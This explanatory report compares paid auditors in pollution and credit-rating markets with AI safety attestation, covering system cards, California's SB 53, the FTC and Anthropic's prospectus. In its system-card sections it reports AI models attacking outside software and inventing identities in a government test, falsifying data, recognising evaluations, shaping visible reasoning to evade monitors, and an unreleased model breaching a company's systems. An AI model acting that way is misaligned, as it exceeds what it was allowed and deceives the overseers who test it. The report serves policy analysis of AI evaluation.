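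| Change | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of lying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 | 0.05 × 400,000 = 20,000 | Lie |
| Central assignment, so the plant cannot drop the auditor | 0 × 100,000 = 0 | 0.05 × 400,000 = 20,000 | Tell the truth |
| More back-checks, so the chance of being caught rises to 0.2 | 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 | 0.2 × 400,000 = 80,000 | Tell the truth |
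| A penalty of 1,600,000 | 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 | 0.05 × 1,600,000 = 80,000 | Tell the truth |

Honesty becomes cheaper than lying if the chance of catching a lie rises above 0.15 with the original penalty, or if the penalty rises above 1,200,000 with the original chance. A small audit firm may not own that much, and raising a fine beyond what a firm owns adds no deterrence. Back-checks are also limited, because a checker can visit a plant and still miss the lie.

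Central assignment looks like the cheapest fix in the table only because the table leaves out bribes. If the plant offers 30,000 for a clean report and the expected penalty is 20,000, the auditor gains 10,000 by accepting. Doubling the chance of being caught to 0.1 raises the expected penalty to 40,000, which is more than the bribe. An auditor who invents readings also saves the cost of taking them, which Duflo and colleagues put at around 26,000 rupees per plant.

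### Why silence can be revealing

The auditor in this example has to report on every plant. But in many markets, sellers decide whether to have a product checked and whether to publish the result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a version of the argument that buyers can learn a lot from a seller's silence. Asseyer and Weksler, in *Certification Design with Common Values*, count both among the sources of what economists call "unravelling".

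Suppose ten used cars are worth 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, and each owner can prove their car's value at no cost. If nobody offers proof, buyers will pay the average, 5,500, so the owner of the best car gains by proving its value. The average of the remaining cars then falls to 5,000, which gives the owner of the next-best car a reason to offer proof too. This repeats until buyers can assume that any car without proof is the worst one.

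The argument holds only if proof is cheap, buyers know that the seller has it, and buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent. With AI, buyers often don't know whether the developer has proof. If a system card contains no result for a particular danger, the developer may have had a bad result or never run the test.

A certifier can supply the proof, but it has its own reasons to withhold information. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that under certain conditions a certifier with no competitors earns most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the certifier passes them all. Buyers will pay 50 for a certified product and assume that an uncertified one is worthless. Every seller will then pay up to 50 for a certificate,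 even though buyers learn almost nothing from it. If the certifier published exact values, sellers of low-value products would not pay that much, and the certifier would lose their business.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. And a simple pass or fail can have innocent purposes, such as protecting trade secrets or sparing buyers the detail. Still, *Coarse Grades* points to a contrast between two American appliance labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the product's expected energy consumption and cost.

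### Shopping for a rating

Competition can make matters worse if sellers choose which results to publish. Lee and Schantl (2017) explain that a bond issuer can often see a credit rating privately before deciding whether to buy it. If two agencies make honest but imperfect estimates and the issuer publishes only the higher one, published ratings will be too high on average.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) modeled this market in *The Credit Ratings Game* and found that, for this reason, two competing agencies served investors less well than one. Agencies in the model also inflate their own ratings more when many investors take ratings at face value, or when the agencies have less reputation to lose. Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they see the rating and that every rating be made public. Paying in advance alone would not stop issuers from hiding ratings they disliked.

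Having buyers pay instead has its own drawbacks. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that buyers learn more from voluntary certification when sellers pay for it. Sellers of good products want the certificate, so buyers can treat its absence as a warning. When buyers pay, the lack of a certificate shows only that nobody ordered one. A certifier paid by buyers also gets more business when they are unsure about quality, so it profits from keeping them unsure.

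This argument assumes that certifiers are honest. Stahl and Strausz leave bribery and pressure out of their model and accept that buyers should pay for credit ratings if these problems are significantly worse when issuers pay. Their conclusion also applies only to voluntary certification, whereas Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit. The Gujarat auditors were plainly not honest under the old terms, so the experiment shows how much the assumption of honesty matters but doesn't contradict the model.

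Stahl and Strausz find that certification for buyers may be better for society when someone else covers part of the cost. Their example is consumer organisations such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which receives government money and tests products for the public.

### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled home loans into securities, and often pooled those securities again into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. They then divided each CDO into slices. The safest slices were paid first and usually carried an AAA rating, the highest available. The banks chose the rating agencies and paid their fees.

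In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. The agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model supported, and the CDOs with the largest such adjustments later had the worst downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next rating down.

The agencies also made honest mistakes. They underestimated how badly mortgages in different parts of the country could default together, and an agency paid by investors might have used equally poor models. But a poor model does not explain why an agency would repeatedly go beyond what its model allowed, or fall short of its own published standard.

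Two other studies that Duflo and colleagues cite come closer to isolating the commercial motive. Another study by Griffin and Tang found that the team monitoring existing CDO ratings at one agency judged them more accurately than the team handling new business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This second study covered ratings of companies, not mortgage securities, and was not a randomised experiment, but its result fits what happened in Gujarat.

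### Can reputation and liability keep a paid auditor honest?

Many businesses pay for their own certificates without scandal. Stahl and Strausz cite evidence that suppliers in the car industry request about 80% of the independent tests on new parts. They think these tests are generally honest because a faulty part eventually fails, the manufacturer can trace it, and the tester then faces legal claims and a loss of reputation. The customer is also a large company with its own engineers.

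Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge higher prices, so reputation had some value there, but not enough to stop auditors from falsely reporting nearly three in ten readings as compliant. The researchers expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate, because each has more to lose. The credit ratings industry, which a few large firms also dominated, is a reason to doubt this.

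Penalties often come late, as the fines over China Forestry did. Standard & Poor's, one of the largest rating agencies, agreed in 2015 to pay US$1.375 billion to settle claims by American authorities over its ratings of mortgage securities, which had collapsed seven or eight years earlier.

Auditors paid by their clients are therefore easiest to trust when a mistake shows up soon, someone can trace it to the auditor, and the victim can recover damages from the auditor. When a mistake may stay hidden for years, the case is stronger for having someone other than the client choose the auditor and for checking the auditor's work.

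### How far this reaches AI

The Gujarat reforms depended on back-checks, in which colleges measured the same chemicals at the same outlet as the auditors, using the same equipment and procedures. The law also set a numerical limit. When an auditor's readings repeatedly differed from the back-checks in the client's favour, there was little doubt that the auditor was misreporting.

Some AI claims can be checked in a similar way. If an evaluator reports a model's score on a particular test, a second team can rerun the test on the same version of the model. A claim such as Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce weapons experts is much harder to check, because if two capable teams disagreed, nobody would know which one to penalise. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward them for guessing the second team's conclusion.

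Advance notice is a problem in both pollution audits and AI evaluations. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. An AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Stiftung Warentest used to order products for testing from manufacturers, but it began buying them in shops after catching one manufacturer manipulating the samples. An AI evaluator could similarly test a released model through an ordinary customer account. This would show whether customers receive the version the developer described, but it would not help with models that the developer has not released or uses only internally.

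Random assignment would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and more of them wanted to join the new scheme than it could take. Far fewer organisations can test a leading AI model for dangerous capabilities, and some of them may have worked with the developer before. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than one year. That would suit AI, but it would also give the auditor and the developer more time to grow close.

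Changing who pays would not remove every source of pressure either. In the worked example, the client worth 100,000 could also stand for an evaluator's access to the developer's next model. Some reformers propose a central fund for AI audits, but evaluators would still depend on the developer for access unless someone else decided who got it.

Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the Board could shut them down and had a record of doing so. An honest report on a dangerous AI model will have a similar effect only if someone who receives it can delay the release or restrict the model's use, and the developer believes they will.

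## System cards and California's law against false safety statements

In Gujarat, the law set the pollution limits and a separate firm took the readings, although the factory chose and paid that firm. With a system card, the developer usually sets the limits, runs most of the tests and announces the result itself. Until January 2026, it also risked little if the announcement was wrong. A California law known as SB 53 then began to penalise the largest developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

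### How a developer reaches its verdict

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives OpenAI's verdicts on three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI judges these against its *Preparedness Framework*, which has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The framework also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

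OpenAI defines these levels in words, so its staff have to choose tests and decide what score would be worrying. A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory skill to judge this.

| Test | Score OpenAI treats as worrying | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
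| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Knowledge gained only by experience | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model. Astra passed the threshold on the third test only because of this choice. OpenAI concluded that three of the four results were worrying and treated Astra as High as a precaution.

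Judgement matters even more for the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI now uses four tests for this level, three of them new, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On a test of predicting which variants of a virus shell will package properly, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. It would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary. It consulted 14 outside experts about the thresholds for the new tests, which it says were difficult to set.

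OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, then recommends safeguards. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. For Astra, the group and the leadership relied on an internal report on safeguards, and the card contains only a public summary of it. Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's process in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model. One team tests for particular capabilities, a second team criticises its work, a "Responsible Scaling Officer" receives the result, and the chief executive makes the decision.

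Developers can also change the thresholds they use to judge their models. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' documents, compares two versions of Anthropic's CB-2 weapons threshold. The older version concerned help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. A model meets the newer version only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet.

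OpenAI has also changed its risk thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had dropped an earlier promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting its framework again, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There are good reasons to revise rules after an accident, but the revisions mean that two system cards from the same company may use the same word for different levels of danger.

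### What outsiders tested on Astra

OpenAI invited several outside organisations to test Astra before release, and it summarises their findings in the card. One of them nearly repeated OpenAI's own measurement, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, wrote the virology questions in the first row of the table. Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's own test, excluding the questions it refused. That is close to OpenAI's 55.78% and far above the 31% that OpenAI estimates for strong expert performance. The score is about as well confirmed as anything in the card, though SecureBio's summary contains no verdict on whether Astra is High or Critical.

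The outside results on cyberattacks are weaker than OpenAI's own. A Critical model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It also gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

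Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular therefore confirmed a large improvement, but not that Astra had crossed the threshold. The conclusion that it had depends on OpenAI's own experiments, and OpenAI withheld the names of the products involved because they might still be vulnerable.

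OpenAI also claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks taken from its staff's work, in which an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In another test, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designed a different test. It gave Astra hard security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, sometimes inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

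OpenAI's summary of this test has no figure for Sol. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported later that month that the institute found such attacks in 29.2% of runs by Astra, the newer model, and 6.3% of Sol's. The institute was unsure how far this reflected Astra's suspicion that the environment was fake, and this bad result doesn't cancel Astra's several good ones. Still, a reader of OpenAI's opening summary would expect Astra to do better than Sol.

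Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days for its evaluation. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning often included remarks that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in so short an evaluation were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI published that conclusion, although it could have presented the result as strong support for its safety claims.

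The card reports no outside test of the claim that Astra is below High on speeding up AI research. OpenAI ran five evaluations of its own. In one, Astra had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments and scored 78.05%, which OpenAI says is below the level it would consider worrying. An outsider could hardly repeat that test without access to OpenAI's internal code.

### What outsiders tested on Opus 5.5

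Anthropic's main claims about Claude Opus 5.5 had less outside support. METR's test covered only the pace of AI research at Anthropic, so only Anthropic's own statements support its claims about CB-2 and alignment.

These cards habitually compare a model with earlier ones, and the CB-2 judgement rested largely on such a comparison. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, Anthropic supported its view of alignment risk by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing "very low" risk. Yet in the summary of the June card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low". This may be loose drafting, but someone who had read only that summary would have thought the assessment was already "low" before Anthropic raised it to that level in September. An outside attester would probably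 have asked Anthropic to use one term throughout.

| Claim | What outsiders did | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Astra scores above experts on virology troubleshooting | SecureBio obtained a similar score | Confirmed |
| Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Irregular found large gains but no success on fully hardened targets | Tested, not confirmed |
| Astra is better aligned than Sol | The UK institute and Apollo ran separate tests, with mixed results | Tested, not confirmed |
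| Astra is below Critical in biology | SecureBio tested related skills but gave no verdict | Developer's word |
| Astra is below High in AI self-improvement | No outside test in the card | Developer's word |
| Opus 5.5 is not dramatically accelerating AI research | METR collected its own evidence on this question | Tested |
| Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 | METR gave no opinion | Developer's word |
| Opus 5.5 did best on Anthropic's alignment audit | METR did not assess alignment | Developer's word |

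### When a developer reports bad news about itself

OpenAI had commercial reasons not to call Astra Critical. The label required it to protect the model more heavily inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet comply. *Path to Astra*, a pre-release update from OpenAI, also said that the company would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results to argue that the threshold had not been met.

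People tend to believe statements that go against the speaker's interests, and with good reason. A lower rating would have served OpenAI better if it had wanted only to sell access quickly. The same card contains other unwelcome findings. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it can control what it writes in its visible reasoning, and that the company would probably be unable to reliably catch the model if it deliberately did badly on a test and tried to hide it. The UK institute found the same increase in control. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

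This should earn only limited trust. A "Critical" rating also has some advertising value, because it signals to security firms and governments that OpenAI has a uniquely powerful product. The rating didn't prevent the release either. Under the promise that OpenAI dropped in 2025, a model this dangerous would have needed safeguards strong enough to reduce its remaining risk to medium. Under the current framework, leadership has to decide that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and that is the decision OpenAI profits from.

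So the admission is good evidence that Astra is dangerous but much weaker evidence that OpenAI has contained the danger. Four private red-teaming organisations tried to break the model's safeguards and found no weaknesses that were serious by the criteria OpenAI wrote. OpenAI does not name the organisations in its account of this work.

Self-certification has the practical advantage that the developer can correct itself quickly. Within three weeks of publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warnings about the alignment results and revised health scores from a misconfigured test. An outside body might have caught the misconfiguration earlier, but only if it had reviewed the health tests.

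### How first-party and third-party reporting compare

Two cards from leading developers are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh, Chim and colleagues (2025) examined how subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices were covered in 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 evaluations from other sources after release. They also interviewed developers. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously.

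The comparison somewhat favours the outsiders, because a researcher who publishes a paper on bias has chosen to study bias, while a release report has to cover many topics. The study also covers social impacts but not catastrophic risks, which the largest developers report on in more detail. But Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders could not report where training data came from, who moderated it or what training cost, because only developers have that information. The interviews suggested that developers gave these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

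*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, covers 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no public information about third-party testing for 23. Unpublished tests may exist, but buyers of most of these agents can see neither the developer's safety results nor any information about third-party testing.

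The Astra card shows how different the two kinds of reporting can look even when both are honest. AI agents can encounter instructions hidden in a web page or document that make them act against their user. In OpenAI's own evaluation, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks on average. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker who tried 15 times would succeed in 8.5% of cases. The figures don't conflict, because the attacks and the way of counting differ, but Gray Swan's is more informative for a customer who expects persistent attackers.

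### What SB 53 requires

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

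A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, including how it uses third parties. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card with this information meets the reporting requirement.

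A developer can therefore comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators. If it used any, it must disclose how far they were involved, but the law doesn't require it to publish their reports or let them approve its description of their work. Earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

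Under California's law, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law.

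Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers originally considered $10 million and added the good-faith exception later, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. They also dropped public disclosure of assessments of models used inside a company. Developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. This leaves a substantial gap, because the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

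Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, notes that they have to justify the omissions. The public still can't check whether the justification is sound.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, contrasts that deadline with California's 15 days. New York's Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator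 to oversee developers. That could matter more than the higher penalty, because the documents have to be read before they can be challenged.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in effect for barely a month when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the group, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required any such model to have safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving people or hiding its abilities. OpenAI released the model without them. If the group was right, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 legally required it to follow.

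OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals by itself over long periods. It said its tests and experts had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had explained this reading in the model's system card, where it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it complied with SB 53.

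The card's explanation helps OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, because readers could see which safeguards it had left out and why. It helps less against a charge of not following the framework. SB 53 penalises that separately, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether unclear wording should be read in the developer's favour. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write more precisely or promise less.

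The Attorney General's office said at the time that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action seems to have become public since. A case under SB 53 can depend heavily on facts that only the developer has. In this dispute, the Midas Project could compare two public documents but could not test whether the model lacked long-range autonomy.

OpenAI has since separated its legal commitments from its wider ones. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. This separation may make the legal duties clearer, but breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework now breaks the framework that California enforces only if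 the governance document contains the same promise.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Federal law could also apply to false safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about their products, and it does not need a special AI law to do so. On 30 September, Reuters (2026) reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. By early October, the commission had not announced a case against any of the laboratories. If it brings one, its power to demand internal documents could matter more than any fine, because it could compare what a developer published with what the developer's staff knew.

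### Does liability make outside attestation unnecessary?

There is a reasonable argument that liability for false statements makes outside evaluation unnecessary. The developer knows far more about its model than an evaluator who visits for three days. If the penalties for false statements were high enough, the developer would have a strong reason to check its own claims thoroughly, and nobody would need to pay an outsider to repeat the work. Liability also covers matters that no evaluator was asked to examine. SB 53 reinforces it by protecting employees who report serious dangers, who may know things an auditor would never find.

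SB 53's penalty is too small to deter false statements. For a company with revenue above $500 million, $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's sales. Suppose a false statement lets a developer launch a month earlier and earn an illustrative $50 million more. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, the penalties would match that gain only after 50 separate violations. Bad publicity or a federal case could cost far more, and investors who relied on a false claim might have grounds to sue, but a developer may reasonably doubt that any of this will happen.

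A larger penalty would also have a drawback. One reader, commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, argues that liability gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring a report with each new model, and its good-faith exception protects developers that speak carefully. The concern is still reasonable for disclosures the law leaves optional. OpenAI's statement that it would probably fail to catch a model hiding its abilities was useful to outsiders, but a cautious lawyer might have removed it.

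Liability also doesn't address honest mistakes. If Anthropic's biologists sincerely and reasonably concluded that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2, but were wrong, Anthropic would have broken no rule and the danger would be just as great. Outside testing can catch what the developer overlooks. For example, the UK institute found behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own tests for forbidden attacks had missed.

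Outside testing can strengthen the law. To show that a safety claim was false, a prosecutor needs evidence from someone other than the developer. And once an evaluator has told a company about a serious problem, the company can hardly call it reasonable to publish a statement that ignores it. This only works if evaluators are free to speak. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. An outside tester under contract who sees a developer misdescribe the results therefore has less protection than the developer's own staff.

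## Safety claims in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for what became the largest share offering on record. Much of it concerns the dangers of the company's own products. A company that sells shares to the public with a false prospectus can be liable under federal securities law, which makes no exception for statements about safety. That liability can far exceed the fine California can impose on a large developer, which is at most $1 million for each false safety statement.

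### Who answers for which part

A company selling shares to the American public for the first time must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The main part of this registration statement is the prospectus, which investors receive. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, so the SEC's staff had almost five months to ask for changes before the public saw it. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains that the company cannot sell the shares until the registration takes effect.

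The SEC reviews a prospectus but does not attest to its accuracy. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The law relies on private parties instead. The company, its chief executive, its chief financial officer, its chief accountant and a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission when it took effect.

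| Who buyers can sue | What they answer for | Their defence |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The whole document | Almost none, since an honest mistake is no excuse |
| Directors, and officers who signed | The whole document | They investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it |
| Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares | The whole document, up to the value of the shares they underwrote | The same |
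| Accountants | Only the financial statements they audited | The same, for that part |

The underwriters do roughly the same job as listing sponsors on European and Asian markets. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). They are paid only if the sale goes ahead, but Section 11 gives them a reason to doubt what the company tells them.

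Under the due-diligence defence, a bank can escape liability by showing that it investigated as carefully as a prudent person would when managing their own property. In a leading 1968 case, the underwriters of BarChris, a bowling-alley builder, failed to establish this defence because they accepted the managers' answers without checking them against the company's records. The sponsors of China Forestry made much the same mistake four decades later.

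Accountants are liable only for what they agree to certify. The law requires their written consent before a company can present them as having audited its accounts, and that consent doesn't extend to the pages on safety, or even to all of the financial figures. Rijo notes that Anthropic's accounts for the nine months to 30 September were unaudited, and accountants who only review interim figures are not liable for them under Section 11.

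This division affects how carefully directors and underwriters should check the safety text. They may rely on audited accounts unless they have reason to doubt them, but they cannot rely in the same way on a statement about, say, Anthropic's misuse filters unless an expert has certified that part and consented to be named. An AI evaluator could legally serve as that expert, but one with METR's resources would have to think hard before accepting liability in a sale of this size.

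### What a false statement could cost

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. If a false statement about its safeguards came to light and the price fell to $50, buyers who still held their shares could claim up to $33 per share, or about $32 billion in total if every share in the offering qualified. The defendants could reduce this by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology stocks, caused part of the drop. Even so, the potential damages are thousands of times larger than the Californian penalty.

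Section 11 measures losses from the price the investor paid, up to the offering price. Someone who paid $111.50, the opening price on the first day of trading, would have lost $61.50 in this example but could claim only $33.

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that buyers on the exchange must also trace their shares to the registered offering. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Once those shares mix with the new ones, many later buyers may be unable to prove which kind they own.

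Legal claims also expire no later than three years after the offering. Most accounting frauds come to light within that time, but a mistaken judgement about weapons might not.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would have considered it important. A false claim about weapons safeguards would probably qualify, since a disaster could ruin the company. But people harmed by a model cannot sue under Section 11 unless they also bought the stock.

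### Why forecasts are less protected in a first offering

Since 1995, companies that already report to the SEC have had a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements such as plans and forecasts. Investors generally cannot sue over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company attached meaningful warnings to it. Congress excluded initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that buyers have no past public reports to help them judge a new company's forecasts.

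Anthropic therefore could not use the safe harbour for its plans to test future models. But courts have separately held that specific warnings can stop a forecast from misleading a reasonable investor, so a company about to list still has good reason to warn at length.

### Warnings, safeguards and promises

According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or about 28%. SpaceX, which also develops AI, devotes 38 of more than 250 pages to them, roughly half that share. Both sections are long by ordinary standards, since SEC rules require a summary when risk factors exceed 15 pages. However, page count is a poor measure of candour about safety, because Anthropic's section also covers matters such as chip supplies from Taiwan and the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

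The best-known warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Others are more specific to the company. Anthropic writes that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes both passages and a warning that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

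Anthropic also describes its existing safeguards, which include automated filters and monitoring, and trusted-access programmes that restrict certain uses to vetted customers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company admits in the filing that people may get around the filters and that staff may accidentally switch them off. It also admits that how carefully it verifies customers depends on how they reach the model.

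The prospectus makes fewer promises. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic promises to keep testing models before release but does not guarantee that the testing will work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic effects.

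| Statement | Type | Could a court test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could pose existential risks | Warning | Hardly, because it asserts only a possibility |
| Filters and monitoring may fail | Warning | Yes, if Anthropic knew of a serious failure and kept quiet |
| Anthropic uses filters, monitoring and trusted access to block misuse | Present safeguard | Yes, from the company's records |
| In September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 targets | Past event | Yes |
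| It will keep testing models before release | Promise | Only if it did not mean it at the time |
| It will commit $200 million to economic research | Promise | The same, although a missed payment would be easy to spot |

A warning can mislead if it presents something as a possibility after it has happened. Courts have allowed investors to sue companies that described a data breach as hypothetical when they already knew of one. Anthropic's warning that its models might gain access to other organisations' systems could have caused the same problem, but the company also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of AI acting in unintended ways, which gives it a much better defence.

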